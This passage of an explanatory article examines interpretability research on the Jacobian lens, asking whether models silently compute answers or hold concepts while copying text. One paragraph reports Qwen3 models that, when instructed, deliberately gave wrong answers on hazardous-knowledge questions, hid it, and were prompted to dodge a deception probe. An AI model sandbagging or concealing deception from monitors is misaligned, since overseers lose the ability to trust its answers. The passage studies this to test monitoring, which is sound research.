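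The averaging is there because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes two things: the model's general tendency to say a word and whatever it is doing with the concept in that prompt. In the question about the animal that spins webs, strengthening "spider" makes the model more likely to answer "8". In a horror story, it might make a scream more likely. If the effect of a direction in context $c$ is $m + d_c$, where $m$ is the same everywhere and the $d_c$ are unrelated to one another and average out to zero, then over $n$ contexts

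$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n}(m+d_c) = m + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n} d_c,$$

and the last term shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. What remains for the spider direction is mostly the tendency to say "spider". *an exploration of the j lens*, a post that applies the method to Google's Gemma-4-31B, makes the same point. Averaging favours directions whose effect on the output is consistent and suppresses those whose effect changes with the context. Sonnet 4.5 didn't need many contexts, since a lens built from ten passages already found hidden intermediate steps better than older methods did.

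Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, derived which features the method tends to pick out. Roughly, these are directions along which a small disturbance grows as it passes through the layers, and grows similarly across different activations. This result is a reason to expect the method to miss some quantities, because its averaging would tend to hide any that a model uses in a way specific to one kind of prompt. Ostrow's group takes no position on whether the features form a "global workspace", as Gurnee's group claims.

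An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and applies the last step directly to the middle-layer activation. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, describes this as finding the token the model would produce if the remaining layers contributed nothing. The method works well near the end of the model, but in earlier layers the activation isn't yet in the form the last step requires, so the result is often gibberish.

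The article compares the logit lens and the J-lens on Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model with 34 layers, using the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" become visible only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "Spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, before words for body parts replace it. Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts, where each prompt requires a known intermediate answer that is not written out. The J-lens found more of these answers in every set, with a modest lead for two-hop facts and a substantial one for arithmetic that depends on the order of operations.

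### The J-space and what lies outside it

At each layer $\ell$, each token $w$ has a J-lens vector $v_w$, which is a row of the matrix $W_U J_\ell$. The score for "seven" is the inner product of $v_{\text{seven}}$ with the activation, apart from rescaling.

There are more tokens than there are numbers in an activation, so a sum of enough J-lens vectors could reproduce any activation at all. Gurnee's group therefore allows only a few vectors at a time, usually no more than 25, and only in positive amounts. The J-space is the set of all such sums. The J-space part of an activation is the sum that comes closest to it:

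$$h_\ell \;\approx\; \sum_{w\in S} c_w v_w, \qquad c_w \ge 0,\quad |S|\le 25.$$

They chose 25 because, in the middle layers, about that many vectors typically improve the fit more than random directions do. Even then, the J-space part explained at most 10 percent of the variation in the activations beyond what random directions explain. Most of what an activation encodes, including a lot of grammar and bookkeeping, is therefore outside the J-space.

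The J-lens also works poorly for concepts that take more than one token to write. When a question depends on photosynthesis, the closest it can get is "phot". Gurnee's group built an alternative, the template lens, which gets a direction for a whole word by averaging activations from passages that stop just before the word would appear. The template lens finds "photosynthesis", but it sometimes shows the final answer without the intermediate steps.

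This limitation makes it harder to test sums less familiar than 3² − 2. A long result that the model writes in several tokens has no J-lens vector of its own. Two-digit results evidently don't have this problem, because the lens could read 21, 42 and 49 from Opus 4.5.

In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. The researchers don't know whether those layers contain nothing that the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read what they contain, perhaps because they are so far from the final layer. The researchers also can't make sense of some readouts in the middle layers.

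Finally, a list of words doesn't include the relations between them. If "nine", "seven" and "equals" all appear at one token, the model could be representing "nine minus two equals seven", or it could have three unconnected traces.

### The readouts at "ook"

The instruction in the citrus version of the painting prompt was to "concentrate on citrus fruits" while copying the sentence. The table gives the words Gurnee and colleagues report from Sonnet 4.5 for this task, for the sum, and for a counting task without copying.

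| Silent task | Token | Words in the lower readable layers | Words in higher layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrate on citrus fruits | "ook" | fruit, thoughts, imagine, thinking, focused, imagery | orange, sometimes lemon |
| Evaluate 3² − 2 | "ook" | arithmetic, math | nine, then seven, with answer and equals nearby |
| Count the characters in each line | line break after a 40-character line | lines, sentence, length | forty, with 39, 41, 43, fifty and thirty |

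In both copying tasks, the top of the list changes in the last few layers to "edly", the token that the model writes next. The silent content is no longer at the top by then, much as "aquariums" fell back to baseline by the final layer in Lindsey's recordings from recent models.

Some of these words are much weaker evidence than others. "Fruit" is nearly a word from the prompt. "Orange" isn't in the prompt, but priming could produce it. Gurnee's group reads "thinking" and "focused" as representing the act of imagining, but the prompt tells the model to concentrate on something, so they may simply echo that instruction.

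"Seven" is stronger evidence because it appears in neither the prompt nor the copied sentence, so the model can't have got it by repeating a word. Whether the model calculated it or remembered the value of the whole expression, it got from the problem to the result without writing out any working.

The result doesn't depend much on the choice of lens. Gurnee's group ran the logit lens on the same prompt, and it also showed "nine" and then "seven", though not "arithmetic" or "math" in earlier layers. A third method, the tuned lens, learns a separate translation for each layer to best predict the model's final output. It mostly gave the next token, as expected from its training, and "nine" appeared only further down the list in some layers.

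"Nine" needs a closer look, because a readable intermediate value isn't always a step in the calculation. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) studied this problem in Ouro, a language model that runs its layers several times in a loop. One of its word problems begins with 30 stickers, adds 30 more and takes away 13. In general the answer is $a+b-c$, and the obvious intermediate is $a+b$. But

$$a+b = (a+b-c) + c,$$

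so an activation that contains the answer and a copy of $c$ already contains enough for a probe to work out $a+b$, even if the model never calculated it. The first study in the paper had no control for this, and a second study added one. Before the model began to write its answer, $a+b$ wasn't readable in either study.

The same identity holds for the painting prompt, since 9 = 7 + 2 and the 2 is in the prompt, but this explanation is less likely there for two reasons. "Nine" reached the top of the list in earlier layers than "seven", so at that depth there was no sign of an answer to add to the 2. Also, unlike a probe trained on sums, the J-lens has no opportunity to learn to add two readable numbers, because its direction for "nine" comes from general text.

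### Counting characters

In the counting task, the model reads a passage of several lines and must silently count the characters in each line. The 40 in the readout isn't in the text, and no single word in the line suggests it. The readout also contains round numbers such as "thirty" and "fifty" and close misses such as 41, which suggests an estimate more than an exact count.

Models keep track of line length when they need it, even without being told to. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage with lines of roughly equal width and gave it one of three tasks. When the model had to continue the text, it broke its lines at about the right column, so it must have had some measure of width. Yet no number appeared among the top three J-lens words at any position in the prompt. When asked how many characters a line had, the model answered 46, and numbers appeared at 20 positions. Numbers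 appeared at even more positions when the model had to give only the first letter of the count, although it never wrote a number. The pattern held on average across eleven passages.

So when a number appears in the J-lens after an instruction, the model didn't necessarily calculate it because of the instruction. The model may have already had the quantity in a form that the lens doesn't pick up, and the task may have caused it to represent the quantity as a word. The instruction in the painting prompt, too, might only make it easier to read a result that the model would have calculated anyway.

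### The same tasks over many trials

One token picked from one prompt could be a fluke, so Gurnee and colleagues ran many trials of all three kinds of task: thinking of a member of a category, evaluating an expression and counting the characters in a line. They varied the phrasing and compared models of different sizes. When the model was told to think about the target, the target appeared in a substantial share of trials, and that share tended to rise with model size. Without any instruction, the target almost never appeared.

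Their rule for the first two tasks is generous. A trial counts as a success if the target tops the J-lens list at any layer and any token position. The painting sentence has at least ten tokens, and the researchers report on 25 layers, so a single trial would offer about 250 chances. If an irrelevant word reached the top in just one of every thousand places, independently, the chance of at least one false success would be

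$$1-(1-0.001)^{250}\approx 0.22.$$

The near-zero baseline rules out noise in the lens, because common chance hits would have turned up there too. But it doesn't show whether the effect comes from the instruction or from the presence of the problem. The baseline prompts evidently included neither the target nor the expression, since the researchers treat prompts that merely mention either one as a separate condition, and a mention alone had almost as large an effect as the instruction.

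The rule has another weakness, which affects only the sums. If an arithmetic problem makes the model's activations favour small numbers in general, the lens might show "eight" at one token, "three" at another and "seven" at a third, and the trial would count as a success. A fairer score would also count the wrong numbers, or check how often the lens shows the answer to a different trial's sum.

For line widths, the researchers did take wrong numbers into account by measuring precision, the share of top-ranked numbers that match the true width. Even in Opus 4.5, precision ranged from 14 to 56 percent, depending on how they phrased the request. These figures are lower than the scores for sums, but the two sets of scores aren't comparable. Counting 40 characters is also harder than squaring 3, so the lower figures don't mean that the scores for sums are inflated.

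The scoring also doesn't measure order. A trial with "seven" but no "nine" would pass, so the systematic results don't show how often the model goes through the intermediate step before the answer. The evidence for ordered steps comes from individual examples, mainly the painting prompt and the longer calculation in Opus 4.5.

### Attempts on open models

Researchers outside Anthropic can't record activations from its models, but they can build a J-lens for models whose weights are public. In *Welcome to the J-Space* (2026), published on the interpretability site Neuronpedia, Lin and Chanin announced J-lenses for 12 such models, including versions of Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen. Anyone can now enter the painting prompt and examine the J-lens output at "ook".

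The lens seems to work on many models besides Claude. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested J-lens vectors in 19 language models with between 410 million and 14 billion parameters. In 18 of them, adding a word's vector about halfway up the model made that word the top candidate for at least 92 percent of the words tried. In the exception, Qwen3-8B, this worked for 52 percent of the words at that depth and 98.7 percent at a later layer. The vectors also predicted fairly well how the scores of all the other words would shift, with an average rank correlation of 0.70, compared with almost zero when the researchers shuffled the words. There is also a contrary post titled *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019 that had no training in following instructions, so it would be a poor subject for the copying task even if the lens worked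 on it.

These results concern the instrument, and nobody seems to have published a systematic repeat of the silent sum on an open model. Only the simpler half of the experiment, in which a model is told to think of something named in the prompt, has good independent support. Kowalski and colleagues found the effect in most of their 25 open-weight models, and Braun and colleagues got their bicycle pictures from another open-weight model. The evidence for "nine" and "seven" during copying still comes from one company's study of its own models.

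### Two silent tasks at once

If "orange" and "seven" are just traces of the prompt, the two traces should be largely unrelated. To test how silent tasks combine, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model two at once while it copied a sentence. It had to concentrate on citrus fruits in both versions, along with farm animals in one and evaluating 3² − 2 in the other.

When the model was given two concepts, the readout at "ook" alternated between citrus words and farm animals, and neither appeared at "on", two tokens later. When it was given a concept and a sum, citrus words appeared at "ook" and the answer to the sum appeared at "on".

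To find out whether this was typical, the researchers looked at every token where one task had a word in the J-lens top ten and calculated how often the other task did too:

$$P(\text{task B in the top ten at a token}\mid \text{task A in the top ten at that token}).$$

For comparison, they took task B's words from a different prompt where B was the only silent task. This control indicates how often the two tasks would coincide if neither affected the other but both tended toward the same kinds of token.

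| Pair of silent tasks | Share a token, both in one prompt | Share a token, control |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| A concept and a calculated answer | 0.09 | 0.29 |

Two concepts share tokens about as often as they do in the control, but a concept and an answer share tokens less than a third as often as in the control for that pairing.

Doing two tasks cost the model little overall, except in the case of the sum. On its own, the answer reached the top five words somewhere in the response in 95 percent of trials. With a concept to think about as well, that fell to 72 percent. The concepts declined only modestly. (The criterion here is looser than in the main experiment, which required first place.)

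Gurnee's group concludes that an ongoing calculation keeps other content away from the tokens it occupies. The model would then be working on the sum while it copies, leaving less room for other things. This fits their finding that the J-space has limited room. When they gave the model lists of unrelated words, it represented about six at a time across the middle layers, but only one or two in any single layer.

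The same numbers could arise without any conflict inside the model. "Seven", "nine", "answer", "equals" and their variants could fill most of the top ten, pushing citrus words to rank 11 or lower. That can't be the whole explanation, because words for citrus fruits and farm animals also compete for ten places and still share tokens normally.

Attention is another possible explanation. The weights in an attention head add up to one across all the earlier positions, so a head that puts more weight on the tokens of the sum puts less on "citrus fruits". This would keep the two apart even if the model had finished the sum before it started copying and was only retrieving the result. But "citrus fruits and farm animals" is a single phrase, and a head might well retrieve both halves together. Nobody has tested this explanation. Testing a sum paired with a second sum, or two concepts in separate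 sentences of the prompt, would help distinguish it from the explanation Gurnee's group prefers.

The experiment makes it less plausible that the recorded activity is just a passive trace of the prompt. If it were, there would be no reason for the traces of the prompt's two parts to appear on different tokens.

### Where the "seven" comes from, and whether anything uses it

The recording at "ook" could reflect either a sum the model works out there or a result it retrieves from earlier tokens, but retrieval more easily explains why the readouts are patchy. In the two-concept prompt, the concepts were present at "ook" but gone from the top of the list at "on". In the other prompt, the answer appeared at "on" but not at "ook". Gurnee's group notes that the contents of the J-space may change more abruptly than those of human working memory, because attention can retrieve earlier material at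 any token.

Comparing layers could help show whether the model calculates "nine" at "ook" or fetches it from an earlier token. Attention in each layer uses the earlier positions as they were when they entered that layer, so the model can't fetch "nine" before some earlier token contains it. If "nine" appeared at "ook" in a lower layer than at any earlier token, the model would have to be calculating it at "ook". The opposite order would prove less, since the model could do the sum once while reading and again while copying. The lens might also miss a "nine" that is there, which could make the comparison misleading.

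A better test would block the copied tokens from attending to the sum and everything after it in the prompt, from a chosen layer upwards. If the block begins in the middle layers, "seven" should still appear if the model fetches the digits early and does the arithmetic at "ook", but should disappear if the model fetches the finished result. Gurnee's group hasn't reported such an experiment and says it hasn't identified the mechanism that puts content into the J-space.

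It is also unclear whether the "seven" has any effect. The J-lens measures an average effect on the model's words over a thousand unrelated passages. That effect may be absent in the painting prompt, where the model copies the same sentence whatever the sum is.

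## What changes when the instruction is reworded or removed

In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues compared instructions to focus on a concept or sum with prompts that only mention it. The mention did nearly as well in both cases. If a model represents "seven" because it obeys an instruction to work out 3² − 2, then removing the instruction but keeping the sum should make "seven" much rarer.

Each kind of prompt had five to eight phrasings. A trial again counted as a success if the target ranked first in the J-lens list at any layer of any copied token.

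| Kind of prompt | Example | How often the target appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | "Concentrate on X while you write" | Most often |
| Mention | X is somewhere in the prompt, with no instruction about it | In most trials, only modestly less often than with focus |
| Don't think | "Whatever you do, do not think about X" | About as often as with a mention |
| Ignore | "X is irrelevant to this task" | Well below a mention, but above zero |
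| No instruction | Apparently no X at all | Almost never |

The mention prompts are a better control than those in the last row because they remove only the instruction. The target appears at close to the same rate with the mention prompts as with the focus prompts, so most of the effect comes from having the target in the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues take the near-zero rate in the last row as confirmation that the prompt context alone doesn't make the target appear, but those prompts seem to lack the target as well as the instruction.

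The scoring rule may hide part of what the instruction does, though. Suppose the copied sentence has ten tokens, and the target has the same chance $q$ of topping the list at each of them, independently. The chance that the trial counts as a success is then

$$1-(1-q)^{10},$$

which is 0.89 for $q = 0.2$ and 0.99 for $q = 0.4$. An instruction that doubled the number of tokens carrying the target would raise the score by only ten points. So the result shows that a mention is usually enough to bring the target up somewhere in the sentence. It doesn't show that the target is equally persistent with and without the instruction. Counting the share of tokens at which the target appears would test that, and the same recordings would be enough to do it.

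### Naming the sum or naming its answer

When merely mentioning a concept is enough to make it appear, the result is easy to interpret as priming. Either "orange" or "citrus fruits" in the prompt can make "orange" appear.

For arithmetic, the interpretation depends on what the prompt mentioned. If the prompt contained "3² − 2" but no request to evaluate it, the model did the calculation without being asked, which is triggered computation. If the prompt contained "seven", the lens may only have picked up that word. That would be priming, and it would not show whether the model needs an instruction to calculate.

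The published description doesn't settle whether the mention prompts for sums contain the expression or its answer. Gurnee and colleagues write that the mention prompts name the target, and for sums the target they look for with the lens is the answer. But they also use "target" for whatever replaces X in "do not think about X". In the sum task, X is presumably the expression, since a model told to concentrate on "seven" would have nothing to work out. It seems more likely that the mention prompts follow the same pattern and contain the expression, which would make "seven" a case of triggered computation.

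A direct test would use "3² − 2" in some prompts and "seven" in others. If the model calculates whenever a prompt contains the expression, "nine" should appear before "seven" for the first group, but there is no particular reason to expect "nine" for the second.

Counting characters is an exception to the pattern in the table. Gurnee and colleagues report that results on this task were different under every kind of prompt, and they suspect it is harder to do and to describe. Their focus phrasings range from a direct request to count the characters to an indirect one to "figure out the column number", which helps explain why precision in Opus 4.5 varied from 14 to 56 percent.

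Versions of the same request differ by up to 42 points, so an average over a handful of them depends heavily on which ones the researchers happened to write. This is unfortunate because an instruction can add the most in counting, where the prompt contains neither the number nor an expression for it.

### Forbidding a thought

Telling the model to "ignore" a target makes the target appear less often than mentioning it without an instruction, and "don't think" makes little difference. Neither produces a rebound, in which forbidding a thought makes it stronger than mentioning it would. Gurnee and colleagues compare the results for "ignore" to the white bear effect in people, but their comparison is with prompts that contain neither an instruction nor the target. The target appeared more often with "ignore" than with those prompts.

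Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, state the condition for a true rebound. With $f_c(h)$ for a probe's score for concept $c$ on activation $h$, it requires

$$f_c(h_{\text{suppressed}}) > f_c(h_{\text{mentioned}}).$$

Researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B requests such as "Describe an arctic environment", and followed some of them with "Do not mention white bear". They trained probes to detect 17 concepts, and left out replies that used the forbidden word. Overall, the probe scores were highest in the mention condition, somewhat lower under suppression and far lower when the prompt never brought up the concept. At the last token, the suppressed concept was easiest to detect in the first few layers and then faded, while in the mention condition it stayed detectable through the later layers.

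However, their mention prompt was "Include white bear in the description", which is an instruction to use the concept and corresponds to "focus" in the experiment on Claude. Their results show that asking for a concept produces more of it than forbidding it does, but they can't show whether forbidding a concept produces more of it than merely mentioning it.

Another of their conditions is closer to triggered computation. The prompt told the model not to mention or allude to "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", without naming the animal. Scores for "white bear" rose well above those for prompts without the prohibition. The model may have worked out which animal was being described, although words like "white" and "arctic" could account for part of the rise.

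The text that follows a prohibition may also affect the results. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025) put different kinds of distracting text after instructions not to mention something. They report that the forbidden concept rebounded immediately after the instruction, and that the rebound was larger when the distracting text was longer or related in meaning. They also report that repetition helped the model suppress the concept. Results from copying one short, unrelated sentence may therefore not apply to longer or more closely related text.

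A prohibition might fail because a model has to represent a concept to avoid it. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest this, but note that their evidence is only correlational. An intervention by Gurnee and colleagues supports the idea in a related task. They wrote sentences that imply a concept without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They then asked the model to name either the country described or a different one.

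The model could still name France after the J-lens vector for "France" was removed in the lower part of the layers where the lens gives readable results. But when it was supposed to avoid the implied answer, it gave that answer about five times as often as before, averaged over 63 such items. Weakening another concept of the same kind, such as a different country, had a significantly smaller effect. The model apparently uses its representation of France to avoid saying "France". A model that is copying a fixed sentence doesn't need to do this, but it may still process "do not think about X" the same way.

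### Why "irrelevant" works better

In every Claude model that Gurnee and colleagues tested, the target's rate was well below its rate under the mention prompts when the prompt said to ignore it. Both kinds of prompt contain the target, so its presence in the prompt can't explain the difference. This is good evidence that the wording affects what the model represents while it copies.

By default, a model represents content that the prompt mentions. Telling it to "ignore" that content weakens the representation more than telling it to "focus" strengthens it, so "ignore" accounts for most of the gap between the two instructions.

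In the example "3² − 2 is irrelevant to this task", the sum comes before the word "irrelevant", so that word can affect only what the model computes or retrieves later, not what it does at the tokens of the sum. With this phrasing, a drop in "seven" during the copying therefore doesn't mean that the model never did the sum.

This fits Lindsey's idea that models mark some parts of a prompt as more worth attending to than others. Calling a concept "irrelevant to this task" is a direct way to mark it as deserving little attention, whereas "whatever you do, do not think about X" is an emphatic command about X. Nobody has tested whether this is why "ignore" works better.

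The advantage may not be general, either. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* replicated Lindsey's experiment on 14 open-weight models and included the focus, ignore and don't-think wordings from the study of Claude. These wordings gave no more control than Lindsey's plain "think" and "don't think", as measured by similarity to a concept vector. The replication also tested replacing the instruction with a statement, "For what it's worth, I often think about" the word, which kept the word after the sentence to be copied. The gap between this statement and its negative version was much smaller than the gap between the positive and negative instructions, so the word's position doesn't explain the effect of "think about".

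The same replication shows a limit to suppression. The researchers told Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B to give wrong answers to questions about hazardous knowledge and hide that they were doing so. Some prompts added that deception was irrelevant to the task, or told the model to suppress its deception features because a probe was reading them. The models still deliberately gave wrong answers in 88 to 96 percent of cases, and none of the additions lowered the probe's score. Models can apparently suppress a concept that plays no part in their task, but here they were still carrying out the deception.

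### A model that can apparently stop thinking of blood

A test on a Google model gives a very different picture of "don't think". *Intentional control of internal states in Gemma 3 27B* compares "think", "don't think" and a prompt that never mentions the concept. It uses Lindsey's words and sentences, and several ways of reading the activations. The most sensitive was a natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes an activation in words. When the model copied a sentence about a sunset while thinking about blood, one description included "red blooms, a crimson stain". Another language model, GPT-4.1, then scored from 0 to 100 how clearly each description referred to the concept. These are the results for eight concepts and 16 sentences:

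| Prompt | Average score over all tokens | Highest score in a sentence, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Think about the concept | 54.4 | 91.4 |
| Don't think about the concept | 1.2 | 10.3 |
| No mention of the concept | 0.04 | 0.2 |

The "don't think" prompt contains the word, yet the word leaves hardly any trace. Either the word alone primes very little or the prohibition cancels the priming. The experiment can't show which, because it has no condition that merely mentions the word. The similar results from Kowalski and colleagues leave the same two explanations open.

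Part of the disagreement with the results from Claude may come from the scoring. Averaged over all tokens, "think" scores about 45 times as high as "don't think". When only the highest-scoring token in each sentence counts, it scores about nine times as high, because the concept occasionally appears at a single token even under "don't think". Gurnee and colleagues' scoring rule is sensitive to these brief appearances. Still, a ninefold difference is far from the near-equality of "focus" and "don't think" in Claude, so the models or the lens must make a difference too. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda reports only "moderate success" in replicating the effect of such instructions on Qwen 3.6 27B and does not break the results down by wording.

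Gemma also often failed to keep the task silent. In 712 of the 2,500 trials with "think", it didn't copy the sentence exactly, usually because it worked the concept into the text. With "don't think", it miscopied the sentence in only four of 2,500 trials. In those four, the sentence contained the forbidden word and Gemma reworded the sentence to avoid it. For example, bread baking in an oven became "warm material" in a "heated compartment".

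The analysis left out all the inexact copies. In the exact ones, the concept was strongest at words such as "the", "of" and "in", which the concept word could plausibly have followed. Kowalski and colleagues attribute a similar pattern to spare capacity at such words, but the inexact copies suggest another explanation. "Think about blood" may work partly by making the model more likely to write "blood", even in copies where it doesn't. The instruction would then have a real effect, but not quite the one people intend when they ask someone to hold a thought.

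### Imagining that JavaScript is Python

Gurnee and colleagues also tested what changes inside a model when it is told to imagine something. They showed a model a piece of JavaScript with the instruction "Imagine that the following code is written in Python", and compared this with a neutral instruction and with real Python code. They did the same with present-tense sentences to be imagined in the past tense, nouns to be imagined as verbs, and lowercase words to be imagined in capitals. Each of the four kinds had 24 examples.

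They measured how strongly the J-lens showed the name of the imagined property, such as "python", at the tokens of the code or text. At the same tokens, they also applied a probe for the property itself, which they built by comparing average activations on text with and without it. They removed the probe's J-space part so that it couldn't simply detect the same word directions as the lens.

The instruction to imagine a property typically raised the property's name in the J-lens by several standard deviations but left the probe within about one standard deviation of its baseline. The probe was working, since text that actually had the property moved it by three to six standard deviations. Conversely, real past-tense sentences moved the tense probe by about six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens list.

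So a model told to imagine Python doesn't process the JavaScript as though it were Python, at least along the direction the probe measures. It keeps an accurate representation of the code and adds the idea of Python. In the tennis experiments, by contrast, imagining the game engaged a brain area that helps plan real movements.

The probe may mostly detect features of the code, such as keywords and punctuation, which an instruction can't change. A more abstract decision to treat the code as Python could exist elsewhere in the activations. The instruction also contains the word "Python", and that mention alone could cause the rise in the J-lens. A control such as "the previous file was written in Python" would show how much of the rise depends on being told to imagine.

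This result shows that a word can appear in the J-lens without the change in processing that the instruction seems meant to produce. It matters more for concepts than for sums, because the instruction contains the word "Python", while a prompt with only 3² − 2 doesn't contain "seven".

### Questions that bring up an unnamed property

Gurnee and colleagues also found cases where a request changes the J-lens readout without naming the word that appears. They put one of two questions before the same short passage, asking the model either to predict the next word or to name a property of the text. They then counted how many of the passage's tokens had the property's name in the J-lens top ten. Because the passage was identical, any difference in the count came from the question.

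One passage led up to an adjective. When the model had to predict the next word, it answered "unacceptable", and "adjective" didn't appear in the readout. When asked for the next word's part of speech, the model answered correctly, and "adjective" or a related word appeared at three positions in the passage. The same pattern held for tense and, in further examples, for British or American spelling, formality, singular or plural, and tone.

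The question doesn't contain the word "adjective", whereas the instruction to imagine does contain "Python". The phrase "part of speech" could prime "adjective", but it should also prime "noun" and "verb", so counting those wrong labels would show how much of the effect is priming. Even with this uncertainty about priming, the result is good evidence that a request can determine which facts about a text appear in the J-lens.

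The difference in the readout between the two questions is weaker evidence that a request makes the model work out a property of the text, such as its dialect. The model used the property under both questions. For example, it continued the passage in British spelling, with "colour", even when the readout barely showed the dialect's name. The question apparently led the model to put into words something it already represented in another form. Similarly, a question about line width brought up numbers that were absent when the model just continued the text.

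The model also needed the name to answer the second question, whereas it never has to say "seven" in the painting prompt. The paired questions show that a request can change the readout when the answer depends on it, but they give less reason to expect the same when the output is a fixed sentence.

### "Damn"

Prohibitions can also bring up words unrelated to the forbidden concept. When Gurnee and colleagues told a model not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while it copied a sentence, the J-lens showed "bridge" and also "damn". They repeated the test with 40 concepts, mostly famous names, on a finished Claude model and its base version. Both copied the sentence perfectly every time.

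With these prompts, suppression almost always failed. The concept reached the top five at some copied token in nearly every trial, whether the instruction was to think about it or not. The table shows how often two other kinds of word reached the top five when the instruction was not to think about it:

| Words in the J-lens | Finished model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Words beginning with "fail" | 93% of trials | 17% of trials |
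| "Damn" | 82% of trials | 30% of trials |

Neither kind ever appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. The prohibition clearly changes what the model represents, even though the concept is present under both instructions. The concept's name can't explain why "damn" appeared, because the positive instruction also names the concept.

Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret these words as a sign that the model noticed it had failed to suppress the thought. They acknowledge that the words might instead be a response to the prohibition itself. People who write about trying not to think of something usually say they failed, so a model could associate the instruction with failure without checking its own activations. The response is less common in the base model, so later training strengthens it, but that training could strengthen an association as easily as it could teach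 self-monitoring.

This experiment can't distinguish the two explanations because suppression failed in nearly every trial. Telling them apart would require trials in which the model is told not to think about something and succeeds. If "damn" and "fail" appeared just as often in those trials, they couldn't be reactions to a failure. Gemma 3 27B seems to suppress concepts well, so it might be suitable for this test if its J-lens shows the same words.
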